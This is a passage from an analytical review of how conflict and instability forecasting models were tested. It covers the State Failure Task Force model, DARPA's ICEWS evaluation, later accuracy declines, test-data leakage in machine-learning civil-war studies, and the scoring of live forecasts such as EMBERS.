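A random ranking would place at least three of four onsets in the top quintile less than 3 percent of the time, so the result is some evidence that the model can forecast. But four onsets are too few to measure its accuracy well, since three hits out of four are compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent. A much better test would use the onsets after 2004, which later researchers examined.

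The ten-year test also didn't compare the model with a simple ranking. Goldstone and colleagues had compared the model with Fearon and Laitin's inputs on the matched sample, but they reported only their own model's results for the ten-year test. A list of countries ordered by infant mortality alone, or one drawn up by regional experts in 1994, would probably have identified a good share of the 21 onsets. Without such a comparison, we can't tell how much the model's inputs other than infant mortality added.

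Even the two-year lead time was slightly overstated. The forecasts for 1996 used conditions in 1994, but the weights came from data that included 1995, so an analyst could have finished the ranking only shortly before 1996. This probably had little effect on the results, since the weights hardly changed when the researchers varied the time lag, but it would matter to an agency that wanted two years to prepare.

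### A retrodiction from 1980

Bueno de Mesquita also used past data to answer critics who doubted that his methods could forecast rare events. In *Judging Judgment*, he claimed that reliable prediction was possible without high rates of false alarms or misses. One of his tests used data from 1980 to retrodict regime change over the next three decades. A rule that predicted "no change" did better than the model in the first decade, but the model did better in the next two.

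He deserves credit for including the baseline and reporting the decade in which it did better. But that decade was the most relevant to a government, since few policymakers plan 20 years ahead.

The "no change" rule may have been easier to beat in the later decades. If it meant that each country would keep its 1980 regime, its accuracy was bound to fall as changes accumulated. Suppose that 2 percent of regimes change each year. After 10 years, 82 percent of countries would still have their original regime, but after 30 years only 55 percent would. By then, a model that predicts a fair number of changes could beat the rule even with little ability to identify which countries would change. A tougher long-run baseline would apply the average rate of change from before 1980.

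Hindsight is a problem here too, as in any test on past events. By the time the article appeared, everyone knew that communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe and that elected governments had replaced many military ones in Latin America.

Bueno de Mesquita's own standard for a fair test required "outcomes not known at the time of the prediction". The retrodiction doesn't meet that standard, even if the model used only data from 1980. He also warned that statistical methods do poorly when the future breaks with past patterns, and many regime changes are breaks of that kind.

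### "Over 80 percent" for policymakers

The Task Force's accuracy figure reached policymakers before the journal article came out. Goldstone (2008) wrote *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability* for the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress funds. In the summary, Goldstone said that certain models had "a demonstrated accuracy of over 80 percent" in identifying political crises early. Goldstone added that some people therefore wondered whether the models should replace traditional analysis.

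Goldstone defined accuracy as the average of the share of crises that the model had flagged and the share of stable countries that it had not. A model that gets 65 percent of the crises and 75 percent of the stable countries right is 70 percent accurate by this measure. An advantage of this definition is that a rule that always answers "stable" scores only 50 percent. But the measure ignores the base rate of crises, so it doesn't show how often a warning proves right. In the 1995 to 2004 test, 7 percent of warnings came true, although someone who hears that a warning system is 80 percent accurate could easily assume that about 80 percent of its warnings do.

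A more serious problem was the report's statement that roughly 90 percent of the countries in the highest tenth of risk scores had experienced a crisis within two years. That figure came from the matched sample, in which the researchers had chosen cases so that one in four was an onset. The table compares this sample with the ten-year test on all eligible countries, using the published counts and about 125 country-years for each tenth.

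| Risk group | Onset followed, matched sample | Onset followed, all eligible countries, 1995–2004 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest tenth | 87% | 11% |
| Second tenth | 61% | 3% |
| Third and fourth tenths | 44% and 26% | 0.4% |

In a real year, the highest-risk tenth contains about 12 countries. A policymaker who took the 90 percent literally would have expected crises in about 11 of them. From 1995 to 2004, the average was between one and two crises a year.

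King and Zeng had identified this mistake seven years earlier: reading frequencies in a matched sample as if they described the world. The caption of Goldstone's graph mentions the randomly drawn sets of stable countries, but a reader would need some training in statistics to see how that affects the percentages. The journal article described the scores more carefully, noting that they were not actual estimates of a country's risk.

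Goldstone acknowledged that a crisis often needs a trigger, such as an assassination or a rigged election, which a model based on slow-moving conditions can't predict. He also warned that errors in the data could compound, and he advised governments to combine the model with experts' judgment.

The report also suggested that such models were much more accurate than the experts. Goldstone gave no success rate for the experts, and he acknowledged that one would be hard to calculate because analysts rarely make forecasts for dozens of countries at once. By contrast, when the CIA reviewed the expected-utility model, it scored the analysts on the same questions as the model.

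## The Pentagon's test of ICEWS and the Arab uprisings

The Task Force tested its own model on crises whose outcomes its members mostly knew already. DARPA, which sponsored ICEWS, tested it more strictly. It hired several contractors, told them what scores they needed to stay in the project, and held back two years of outcome data to grade them on.

### From news stories to forecasts

The Lockheed team's coding program, Tabari, searched the opening sentences of each news story for names and verb phrases from its dictionaries. It would code the invented sentence "Philippine soldiers attacked a rebel camp" as an attack, with the army as the source and the rebels as the target, and record the date. The dictionaries had about 15,000 verb phrases and 20,000 entries for political actors. According to Schrodt, the program coded 26 million sentences in six minutes.

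The software also made many mistakes. It could misread sports stories as conflict because reporters write about "battles" between countries, and sport made up as much as a third of the stories from quiet places such as Australia. An article about a Second World War anniversary could look like new fighting between the United States, Germany and Japan. Ward and colleagues report that improvements to the software raised the share of correctly coded events from 50 percent to over 70 percent, while human coders reach about 80 percent at best. The forecasting models mostly used totals, such as the number of threats a government made against opposition groups in a month, so random errors partly canceled out. Systematic errors, such as those caused by heavier press coverage of one country, don't cancel out.

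The models forecast five types of event.

| Event type | DARPA's definition, in brief |
| --- | --- |
| Domestic political crisis | Serious opposition to the government, such as disruptive strikes, that falls short of rebellion or insurgency |
| Rebellion | Organized opposition that seeks autonomy or independence |
| Insurgency | Organized opposition that seeks to overthrow the central government |
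| Ethnic or religious violence | Violence between groups that is not aimed at the government |
| International crisis | Conflict between states, or tension that could lead to it |

*Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) Computational Social Science Experimental Proving Ground* (2008), a set of slides by Sean O'Brien, the project's director at DARPA, lists the models that the Lockheed team combined. Most were statistical. Michael Ward's group, then at the University of Washington, used trade, the movement of people and social similarities between countries. Two models from the University of Pennsylvania were agent-based, meaning they simulated many individuals or groups following set rules to see whether unrest developed. These took more work to build, and one covered only six countries and the other four, all considered hard to forecast.

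Another model, a Bayesian network, learned from past cases how to combine the forecasts. The combination beat every individual model because the models tended to fail on different countries. Lockheed later used a weighted average instead, with weights based on how well each model had forecast previously. If a model with a weight of 0.7 put the chance of a rebellion at 80 percent and one with a weight of 0.3 put it at 30 percent, the combined forecast would be 65 percent.

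### DARPA's pass marks

The figure of 80 percent accuracy was a target before it was a result. When Lockheed Martin (2007) announced its $1.3 million contract for the first phase, it said the system would predict crises with more than 80 percent accuracy. DARPA's pass marks for that phase were accuracy above 80 percent, a hit rate of 80 percent and precision of 70 percent. (Schrodt's later slides give 75 percent for precision.)

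The contractors received data on crises in the 29 Pacific Command countries from 1998 to 2004, and DARPA held back the 2005 and 2006 data for the test. The contractors had to forecast the five event types up to six months ahead. They also had to forecast each country's highest level of conflict, on a scale from 0 (no crisis) to 4 (war).

Only the Lockheed team passed. O'Brien's slides show its scores in a bar chart without numbers, but they indicate where it met all three targets. They also include quarterly results, a stricter measure that DARPA had planned as a goal for the second phase.

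| | First-phase test | Quarterly results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest level of conflict | Passed | Passed |
| Rebellion | Passed | Passed |
| Insurgency | Passed | Passed |
| Ethnic or religious violence | Passed | Just short |
| Domestic political crisis | Fell short | Fell short |
| International crisis | Fell short | Fell short |

DARPA used the marks in December 2008 to decide which work to keep funding, and it awarded the contracts for the second phase in March 2009.

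Setting the marks in advance fixed the biggest weakness of the CIA's review, which hadn't defined a hit. DARPA couldn't lower the standard unnoticed after seeing the scores. Contractors also had to meet the marks on all three measures, so none could pass on accuracy alone. Some teams failed the test, so passing it was some evidence of a system's quality.

But the rules were lenient in other ways. DARPA counted only each team's best three event types out of five, and the Lockheed team passed on exactly three. A team with an even chance of passing on each type, independently of the others, would pass on all three types named in advance only 12.5 percent of the time, but it would pass on at least three of the five half of the time.

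The teams could also decline to forecast. A probability of two-thirds or more counted as a forecast that the event would happen, one-third or less as a forecast that it wouldn't, and anything in between as no forecast. In O'Brien's sample table for Bangladesh, the probability of an international crisis fell in the middle range in four of eight quarters. Schrodt's formula for accuracy counts only the predictions made, so it would leave those quarters out. A cautious team could therefore raise its accuracy by skipping the hard cases, but this would lower its hit rate, which counts every conflict that occurred.

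Finally, DARPA withheld its own coding of 2005 and 2006, but the contractors could easily have known what happened in those years. They started work in October 2007, a year after Thailand's army seized power. There is no sign that anyone cheated, but even an honest researcher choosing between two versions of a model may prefer the one that gives sensible answers about recent events. DARPA's plan for the second phase dealt with this by requiring real-time forecasts, and it also required accuracy above 85 percent. Mark Hoffman, a senior manager at Lockheed, later told AFCEA that the program had met DARPA's metrics, but AFCEA's article doesn't include the scores.

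### What simple rules would have scored

O'Brien's slides don't compare the contractors with a baseline. Some baseline scores can be worked out from Schrodt's slides, which report how well a later model, built on different news data, forecast the same kinds of events. For 2005 and 2006, that model's accuracy, precision and hit rate together imply that rebellions were under way in about 21 percent of cases and international crises in about 12 percent. A rule that always answered "no" would then have been about 79 percent accurate for rebellion and 88 percent for international crisis, so a model needed little or no forecasting skill to reach the 80 percent accuracy mark.

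Hit rate and precision were a better test than accuracy, because always predicting "no" gives a hit rate of zero. Schrodt's later model was 92 percent accurate on international crises in those years but would still have failed, with a hit rate of 66 percent and precision of 65 percent.

Parus Analytics' *Forecasting Papers* describes another model of ICEWS events in the same 29 countries, tested on samples with equal numbers of events and non-events. Guessing scores 50 percent on such a sample, and the model scored about 60 to 70 percent, even on the data used to fit it. The Lockheed system may well have done better, but the result shows how far an accuracy figure can fall when easy non-events no longer make up most of the sample.

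A "no change" rule would have been much harder to beat than "always no". DARPA scored whether a rebellion was going on, not whether a new one had started, and rebellions often last for years. Suppose that 6 of the 29 countries had a rebellion at the end of 2004. Five of these lasted through 2006 and one ended after a year, while a new rebellion began elsewhere at the start of 2006. Someone who assumed that every country would stay as it was at the end of 2004 would have these results over the eight quarters:

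| | Rebellion | No rebellion | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast rebellion | 44 | 4 | 48 |
| Forecast none | 4 | 180 | 184 |
| Total | 48 | 184 | 232 |

That is 97 percent accuracy, with a hit rate and precision of 92 percent. The rule passes easily but misses the only new rebellion, the one a commander would most want to know about.

Ward and colleagues tested their insurgency model on the first three months of 2011, using data they received only after finishing the model. This was a good precaution, because they had tuned earlier versions to do well on the test data as well as the training data, a risk they call "second-order over-fitting". The model gave its highest probabilities of insurgency to the Philippines and India, and both did have insurgencies. But Maoist guerrillas had been fighting in both countries for decades, so anyone predicting no change would have picked them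 too.

Passing DARPA's test therefore showed that the Lockheed system could track conflicts in Asia fairly reliably, but it was much weaker evidence that the system could warn of new ones. DARPA could easily have tested these abilities separately by scoring the quarters in which a country's status changed on their own, although there would have been few such quarters in two years across 29 countries.

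### Egypt and the critics

Protests drove out Tunisia's president in January 2011 and Egypt's in February. *Wired* magazine then criticized ICEWS for failing to foresee the uprisings. *Fortune-Tellers of Foreign Policy*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, took up the criticism, saying the project had cost hundreds of millions of dollars and predicted no better than a handful of area specialists. That cost is far above Schrodt's figure of $40 million. The comparison with specialists is plausible, but DARPA's published results can't be used to test it because they include no forecasts by specialists.

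Ward's team replied on its blog, Predictive Heuristics, that the project covered only Asia at the time. This fully answers the charge that ICEWS got Egypt wrong, since it had made no forecast for Egypt. The failure to forecast the uprising there doesn't refute DARPA's test either, because none of the 29 countries in the test was in the Middle East.

But because the test didn't cover the Middle East, the sponsor couldn't cite it as a reason to expect good forecasts there. The Lockheed team had also fallen short, even in Asia, on domestic political crises, which under DARPA's definition included mass protests against a government.

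The Asian models might also have done badly in the Arab world because of how they related unrest in one country to risk in others. O'Brien listed a "repulsion" effect among the first phase's discoveries, in which unrest in one country made it less likely in others with similar patterns of events. Ward and colleagues also found that a domestic crisis in neighboring countries lowered a country's own risk. In early 2011, a model with this rule would have lowered its risk estimate for Libya because of the turmoil in neighboring Tunisia and Egypt. When Ward's team later fitted a model of civil conflict to worldwide data, conflict nearby raised the risk instead. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, since they concern different outcomes, but they are a good reason to test a model in a new region before relying on it there.

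Covering the region wasn't enough by itself. The Task Force's global model missed several of the 2011 crises too.

### The worldwide model and its four new conflicts

ICEWS expanded to the whole world in 2011, and in 2013 Ward and colleagues published a worldwide model that made monthly forecasts of civil conflict for six months ahead. It combined news events with child mortality, regime type, the share of the population excluded from power, and conflict in nearby countries. It also gave each country its own starting level of risk, estimated from its history. Ward and colleagues wrote that the model was about as accurate on later events as on the past data.

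| | Data used to fit the model | Later data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 97% | 94% |
| Hit rate | 84% | 70% |
| Precision | 88% | 86% |
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Country-months with conflict | 2,468 | 286 |

The claim holds for AUROC and precision but not really for the hit rate, which fell by 14 points. On the later data, the model was more accurate than a rule of always answering "no conflict", which would have been right 86 percent of the time.

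The 286 cases are months in which a country had a conflict, whether old or new. Only four conflicts began during the test, which ended in December 2011.

| Country | Conflict began | Model's probability for that month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senegal | December 2011 | 26% |
| Nigeria | March 2011 | 11% |
| Libya | March 2011 | 0.04% |
| Syria | October 2011 | 0.04% |

At the 50 percent cut-off used for the headline figures, the model flagged none of the four. Lowering the cut-off to 10 percent would have flagged Senegal and Nigeria but increased the number of false alarms from 33 to 117. The model gave Libya and Syria probabilities below 1 in 2,000, too low for any practical cut-off to flag them.

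Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the model performed less well in this period than its other statistics suggest. Four new conflicts are too few to estimate its hit rate for onsets precisely, but probabilities that low are bad misses. Part of the explanation may be that neither Libya nor Syria had a recent civil war to raise its starting level of risk.

The four new conflicts account for at most 24 of the 286 conflict-months, even if all four continued until the end of the test. The other 262 or more, over 90 percent, came from conflicts already under way. A "no change" rule could have predicted most of those, and its hit rate might well have exceeded the model's 70 percent. Its precision would depend on how many old conflicts ended, which can't be calculated from the article's totals.

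Ward and colleagues chose not to test such a rule, explaining in a footnote that a model based on past conflict can't count as a theory of how rare conflicts begin. That is a fair reason for a scholar who wants to explain wars, but a commander deciding whether to rely on the forecasts needs to know whether they're better than assuming next month will look like this one.

They compared their results with those of Fearon and Laitin's civil war model, which had an AUROC of only 0.65 on the conflicts of 2000 to 2009. That comparison unfairly favors the new model, because the old one had to identify onsets, while the new one was mostly recognizing conflicts that had already begun.

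The team confuses the two tasks on its own blog. The post *Prediction versus Explanation?* calls the 286 conflict-months "conflict onsets", which would mean that the model had predicted 70 percent of new conflicts. The post also gives Syria a probability of one in ten before its war, but the article gives that figure for Nigeria.

None of this tested the model on Egypt, because the fall of a president to mass protest isn't a civil conflict by the article's definition. The worldwide model did badly on the wars in Libya and Syria, the part of the Arab uprisings that it did cover. The critics of 2011 had blamed ICEWS for forecasts it never made, but their doubts about its ability to foresee such upheavals seem more justified given the later results.

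### What the military did with it, and the public data

The commands had started using ICEWS before these results came out. A March 2013 Pentagon briefing (DoD 2013) quotes General Douglas Fraser of Southern Command, which covers most of Latin America, saying "W-ICEWS is my ISR". W-ICEWS is the worldwide version of the system, and ISR stands for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. By then, staff could access the system through Strategic Command's planning software on the government's classified networks.

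The general's praise shows that he found ICEWS useful, but it doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate. Much of the system's value may have come from monitoring. News stories entered the database within 10 to 15 minutes, and analysts could set alerts for an organization or a type of event.

Lockheed's favorite example of a successful forecast was Paraguay, whose congress removed the president in a rapid impeachment in June 2012. According to AFCEA, the system had indicated three months earlier that a domestic political crisis might occur there. This was a good forecast for a country that few people were watching, but ICEWS covered five event types in 177 countries, so it made 885 forecasts each month, and some surprising ones were bound to come true. To judge the Paraguay forecast, we'd need to know how many other countries had an equally high probability that month but no crisis.

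DARPA also wanted ICEWS to advise commanders on what to do. The 2007 contract announcement promised combinations of strategies and tactics, and the plan for the second phase included modeling how diplomatic, military and economic actions affect instability. The first-phase test scored only forecasts, so it did not show whether ICEWS could give good advice.

Other agencies treated the forecasting question as largely settled. When IARPA described Mercury, a program to forecast events from intercepted foreign communications, it cited ICEWS as an example of research showing that public data can "accurately forecast societal events". Forecasters on Tetlock's team in an IARPA tournament also received information from ICEWS, starting in what Predictive Heuristics calls the tournament's third season.

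In 2015, after a long delay, the public gained access to the ICEWS event records through Harvard's Dataverse, an online archive for research data. The first release covered 1996 to 2014, and updates followed. A successor dataset, POLECAT, replaced ICEWS in 2023. The data let outsiders build their own models, including civil war forecasts that other researchers soon disputed. But the release did not include the monthly forecasts that the commands had received, so outsiders still can't check how often those were right.

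## Re-analysis by outsiders: fading accuracy and leaked answers

Outside researchers have re-examined forecasts of civil war and instability by running the same models on later years and by checking the code behind the published scores. Several of those scores turned out to be much too high.

### The Task Force model after 2004

In the Task Force's own test on 1995 to 2004, 18 of 21 onsets occurred in the fifth of countries that its model ranked as most at risk. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) applied the model to the following decade, when only 6 of 17 onsets, or 35 percent, occurred in the top fifth. A random ranking would have placed three or four there.

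Luck matters a lot with so few onsets, so the table gives a rough 95 percent range for each hit rate.

| Onsets counted | In the top fifth | Hit rate | Rough range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, 1995–2004 | 18 of 21 | 86% | 64–97% |
| All, 2005–2014 | 6 of 17 | 35% | 14–62% |
| Only those the Task Force had not used to build the model, 1995–2014 | 9 of 21 | 43% | 22–66% |

The drop between the two decades is probably real. If the true hit rate had stayed the same, a gap this large would turn up about twice in a thousand tries. But 17 onsets are too few to tell whether the model still predicted better than chance, because a random ranking would do at least as well about one time in nine. Onsets also come in clusters, so the uncertainty is somewhat larger than these ranges indicate.

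The 43 percent is probably the fairest estimate of the accuracy a forecaster could have expected from the model. It covers the 17 onsets from 2005 to 2014 and the four earlier ones that the Task Force had not used to choose the model's inputs. The model identified three of those four. The overall rate is about twice what guessing would achieve and half the Task Force's 86 percent.

Bowlsby and colleagues also found that the model's predictive power had varied substantially over time. It peaked in 1995 to 2004, the years Goldstone and colleagues had used to validate it. If we calculate the AUROC from the counts, treating the top fifth as flagged and ignoring the rest of the ranking, it is 0.83 for 1995 to 2004 and about 0.58 for 2005 to 2014, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The full rankings would give somewhat different figures. The Task Force's article came out in January 2010, so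 most readers saw the 86 percent figure when the model was already halfway through the weaker decade.

The fall in accuracy would have made the watch list much less useful to an agency. In the original test, the model caught 18 onsets and raised 233 false alarms, or about 13 for each onset caught. A list of the same length that caught only six of the 17 onsets would have about 41 false alarms for each. The other 11 happened in countries that weren't on the list.

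Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings of 2011 don't fully explain the decline. The uprisings are an obvious possible cause because they broke out in autocracies, and the model treats full autocracy as the safest kind of regime. The counts weakly support the finding. The uprisings toppled or seriously threatened governments in about six countries. Even if the model had missed an onset in all six, excluding them would raise its hit rate only to 6 of 11, or 55 percent. But with only 11 onsets, the true rate could be as high as 83 percent, so the hit rate alone can't show whether the uprisings fully explain the decline.

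### Why the accuracy fell

Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. This is plausible because many countries became partial democracies after the Cold War, and the model's strongest warning sign is a partial democracy split by factions. A model trained on data from the 1990s would predict well as long as new crises kept occurring in such countries.

Goldstone and colleagues had found no effect of time, but they had checked only whether onsets were more common in some periods than in others, after allowing for the model's inputs. Onsets could stay equally common while their causes changed. If factional democracies produced ten onsets in one decade and autocracies produced ten in the next, the total would be the same, but a model trained on the first decade would miss most of the onsets in the second.

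Alternatively, the model may have had the wrong inputs from the start. Regime type might have stood in for something that coincided with it in the 1990s, such as the sudden loss of aid from a superpower. The model could then have become less accurate even though the real causes stayed the same. This is hard to distinguish from a change in causes using forecasts alone, and the model's users would see the same misses in both cases.

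Measurement error is a weaker explanation. Data errors that are equally common in every decade lower a model's accuracy throughout, so they would have to get worse after 2004 to cause a decline. Hindsight in the scoring of factionalism could have produced the decline by making the model look more accurate for the 1990s than for recent years.

The Task Force's search for inputs must also have contributed to the decline, since it kept those that worked best on onsets through 2003, and a model built that way normally loses some accuracy on new cases. But the search can't explain all of the decline, because it also covered the decades before 1995, and the model did less well on those.

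Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems with a model of nonviolent uprisings by Erica Chenoweth and Jay Ulfelder and a model of armed conflict by Håvard Hegre and others. Chenoweth was also an author of the re-analysis. Because all three models lost accuracy, a quirk of the Task Force's method is less likely to be the cause. But the three cases aren't independent evidence, since the same upheavals could have made all of the models less accurate.

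In *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?*, Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk (2021) assessed the armed conflict model more favorably. They compared forecasts that Hegre's team had made in 2011 with the conflicts of 2010 to 2018, and judged the forecasts "meaningful and reasonably accurate", while acknowledging some misses. Two of them had helped to build the model, but they couldn't adjust the forecasts, which were already public. The two assessments are compatible, since a model can lose accuracy and remain useful. Armed conflict is also easier to predict than onset, because many conflicts continue from one year to the next.

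### How answers leak into a test

The Task Force's model did score well on its test data, but Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found that the scores reported for some newer models were invalid. By then, many political scientists had moved from logistic regression, an older method that gives each input a single weight, to machine learning, which can pick up more complicated patterns. Several articles reported near-perfect forecasts of civil war.

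In a search of work published between January 2016 and May 2021, Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 articles that forecast civil war, tested their models on separate data and shared complete data and code. Four of the 12 contained serious errors caused by leakage from the test cases. These were the only four that claimed machine learning was far better than logistic regression, and all had appeared in leading journals of political science or international relations.

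An earlier version of their study, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), explains in detail what went wrong in a 2016 article by David Muchlinski and colleagues. The article used a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees. The error happened in these steps:

1. Muchlinski's team trained the model on an existing dataset and collected a separate test set of 896 cases from after 2000, with 19 civil war onsets.
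2. More than 95 percent of the values in the test set were missing. Of the 90 inputs, 70 had no values at all. The article didn't mention this.
3. The team filled the gaps with a program that estimates a missing value from whatever else the data contain about a case. They ran it on the training and test data together, and the data included the outcomes, war or peace.
4. The program therefore gave the test cases that had ended in war values typical of war, and gave the peaceful ones values typical of peace.
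5. The random forest "forecast" the outcomes from those values.

In an invented example, a model's only input is agricultural exports as a share of the economy. The share is usually about 10 percent in the peaceful training cases and varies widely in the others. Two test countries have no figure for it, so the program fills in 10 percent for the one that stayed at peace and 25 percent for the one that had a war. The model has learned to predict peace when the share is 10 percent, so it gets both countries right. Nobody knows what either country really exported, and the filled-in figures contain no information except the outcome the model was supposed to predict.

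The error helped the random forest more than logistic regression because a random forest can single out a narrow band of export values around 10 percent. Logistic regression gives exports a single weight, so its estimated risk can only rise or only fall as exports increase. In the real data, export shares for war and peace overlapped a good deal, but the values the program filled in for the training cases did not overlap at all.

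Kapoor and Narayanan also demonstrated the effect with made-up data. They created 2,000 cases, half of them wars, with one input that was slightly higher on average for wars. With complete data, the best possible rule would be right about 69 percent of the time. They then deleted some of the values, filled the gaps in the same faulty way and tested a random forest. With 95 percent of the values gone, a forecaster without leaked answers would be right about 51 percent of the time. But the random forest's measured accuracy rose as they deleted more data.

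### Scores before and after correction

To correct the 2016 result, Kapoor and Narayanan filled the gaps using only patterns from the training data. The table shows how correction affected each article's main machine learning model and the logistic regression model that did best after correction. The scores are AUROCs except in the last row, which gives accuracy.

| Article | Machine learning: reported | Corrected | Logistic regression: reported | Corrected |
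| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang (2019) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues (2019) | 99.0% | 97.4% | 98.7% | 97.2% |

In the first of these studies, correction lowered the random forest's score from nearly perfect to slightly below an older model's. Even that ranking means little, because with 19 onsets, an AUROC of 0.64 has a rough 95 percent range of 0.50 to 0.78, and 0.50 is equivalent to guessing. Kapoor and Narayanan don't recommend testing any model on data that are 95 percent missing. The correction invalidated the original evidence but shows very little about how well random forests can forecast wars.

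Colaresi and Mahmood, and separately Wang, had reused training data that Muchlinski's team had already filled in, so they inherited the error. Two groups of critics, Wang among them, had also examined the 2016 article's methods, and Muchlinski's team had responded with revised code that still contained the faulty step. None of these outside researchers had noticed that most of the test data did not exist.

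The 2019 article by Aaron Kaufman and colleagues had a simpler problem. Its model's inputs revealed the outcome it was supposed to forecast. They included other researchers' counts of the civil wars in progress in the same country and year, and the war's duration, which was blank unless a war had started.

The article also tested its models on whether a civil war was going on, although its abstract described the task as predicting whether one would start. It compared them with a rule that always predicts peace, which was right 86.1 percent of the time. A "no change" rule that repeats the previous year's outcome was right 97.5 percent of the time, and after the correction none of the models beat it.

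Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that machine learning is not substantively better at predicting civil war than decades-old logistic regression models, even though researchers designed those models to explain wars rather than predict them. The finding applies to yearly data with at most a hundred or so onsets to learn from. Better data might still give the newer methods an advantage.

Their definition of leakage covers parts of the Task Force's work, though they did not examine that work. It includes choosing a model's inputs with the help of the test cases, as the Task Force did for most of 1995 to 2004. It also includes testing on an unrepresentative sample. Their example is a study of autism diagnosis that left out the borderline patients, who are the hardest to classify. The Task Force's matched sample similarly left out countries that became unstable a little too late to count as onsets.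 These problems also inflate a score, but they are much milder than filling in the test data from the answers, and the 86 percent was never as wrong as the 0.94.

### A dispute over forecasts built on ICEWS data

Once the ICEWS event records were public, academics could use them to try to forecast civil wars from month to month. ICEWS has more than 300 categories of events, from denying responsibility to ethnic cleansing. Most forecasters had merged these into a few broad groups, such as hostile words and hostile deeds. *Forecasting Civil Wars* (Blair and Sambanis, 2020) describes a small model built instead around the kinds of events that are important in theories of escalation. They reported AUROCs of 0.82 for forecasts one month ahead and 0.85 for six months ahead, and wrote that their model beat more mechanical uses of the same data.

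Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021) reran the analysis in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict* and reached the opposite conclusion. They had a stake in the answer because Michael Ward had led one of the ICEWS modeling teams, and Blair and Sambanis had cited earlier work by Beger and Ward as an example of merging events too broadly. However, they used public data that anyone else could check.

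They objected mainly to how Blair and Sambanis had computed the AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. This curve plots a model's hit rate against its false-alarm rate as the cut-off for flagging a case gets lower. The test period had only 11 onsets, so the hit rate can take only 12 values and the curve rises in steps. Blair and Sambanis instead measured the area under a smoothed curve, using a method that assumes the model's scores follow one bell-shaped distribution for onsets and another for everything else.

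The area under the staircase is the model's actual AUROC on the test cases. The area under the smooth curve is an estimate of it, and its accuracy depends on the assumption about the distributions. The two would probably be close with hundreds of onsets, but there were only 11, and the choice of curve determined which model scored highest. When Beger and colleagues used the staircase and fixed some other mistakes, several of the mechanical models outperformed the one built on theory.

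They also found that Blair and Sambanis had set up two of the rival models incorrectly, and that the scoring of forecasts for the first half of 2016 had counted ongoing civil wars instead of onsets. Ward's own team had made the same mistake on its blog in 2013.

Blair and Sambanis (2021) replied in *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?* that the critics' claim was false. They argued that it depended entirely on "a minor technical question" about smoothing, which they considered a matter of judgment. They also extended their analysis and reported that their model did as well as or better than the alternatives on a range of other measures.

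The extra measures support their case, but the argument about smoothing weakens it, because a result that a minor technical choice can reverse is not reliable. The unsmoothed staircase is also the safer default. It requires no assumption, and most other researchers use it, so scores are easier to compare.

Kapoor and Narayanan's results suggest that the data could not have settled the dispute. They accepted the smooth curves and found that the theory-based model's lead over four alternatives could be due to chance, for both the one-month and six-month forecasts. The one-month model's AUROC had a 95 percent range of 0.66 to 0.95, and the ranges for the alternatives were nearly identical. Its lead over one of them was about 0.03. With 11 onsets, moving one from the top of the ranking to the middle changes the AUROC by about 0.045, so a single war could have erased that lead.

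The dispute also drew attention away from how hard it would be to act on any of these forecasts. The test covered 15,744 cases, each of them one country in one month, and only 11 were followed by an onset, fewer than one in a thousand. If a model ranked all 11 in the top tenth, its AUROC would be at least 0.90, higher than either side's models achieved in the main comparison. But if it issued a warning for every case in that tenth, more than 99 percent of the warnings would be false alarms. Beger (2016) had warned in *Precision-Recall Curves* that the AUROC is misleading for rare events for this reason, and recommended measures based on precision.

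Researchers still disagree about what theory adds to conflict forecasting. *The role of theory in conflict prediction* (University of the Bundeswehr Munich, 2026) describes machine learning as the dominant approach to forecasting violent conflict. It calls comparing models with different theoretical components a "naïve" way of bringing in theory.

### What the outsiders needed

All of these checks relied on files that the original researchers had shared, such as those on the Task Force's download page, *Supporting Data and Documentation* (2010). Bowlsby and colleagues have also posted their data, so anyone can recalculate the 35 percent figure.

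Kapoor and Narayanan found 15 articles that met their other criteria, but three came without full data and code, so nobody knows whether those three contain similar errors. Muchlinski's team hadn't released the code it used to fill in its training data. For 777 cases, the original dataset didn't record whether a civil war began, but the filled-in version listed them all as peace. Kapoor and Narayanan couldn't find out why.

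Even so, outsiders could find these mistakes and measure how much they mattered. They can't do that for the CIA's review of the expected-utility model, because the review's cases remain unpublished. They couldn't tell from the 90 percent figure whether the review contained an error as large as the one in the 2016 article. The CIA funded both that model and the Task Force's, which is the forecasting model that outsiders have checked most thoroughly.

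## Live forecasts scored by someone other than the builder

In a live test, the forecaster delivers each dated forecast before the event, so the outcome can't leak into the forecast. Another organization decides what happened and calculates the score. It receives every forecast, so the builder can't leave out the bad ones.

Neither Bueno de Mesquita's published forecasts nor DARPA's test of ICEWS met all of these conditions. EMBERS, an IARPA-funded system for forecasting protests, came much closer.

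### EMBERS and protests in Latin America

A team of universities and companies led by Virginia Tech built EMBERS to forecast strikes, marches and other civil unrest in ten Latin American countries. It started in November 2012 and ran around the clock, using news stories, blogs, tweets, Facebook event pages, exchange rates and other public data. Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues (2014), in *'Beating the news' with EMBERS*, write that the system emailed its alerts to IARPA and to MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. The date of the email counted as the date of the forecast.

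Each EMBERS alert gave the day and city of a predicted protest, the group that would take part, the reason, whether it would be violent, and a probability. MITRE's analysts read newspapers and compiled a monthly list of the protests that had happened. The EMBERS team had no part in making this list.

An alert could match a protest in the same country if the predicted and actual dates were at most seven days apart. A stricter version also required the predicted and actual locations to be within 300 kilometers of each other. The scoring program then paired alerts with protests one to one to maximize total quality.

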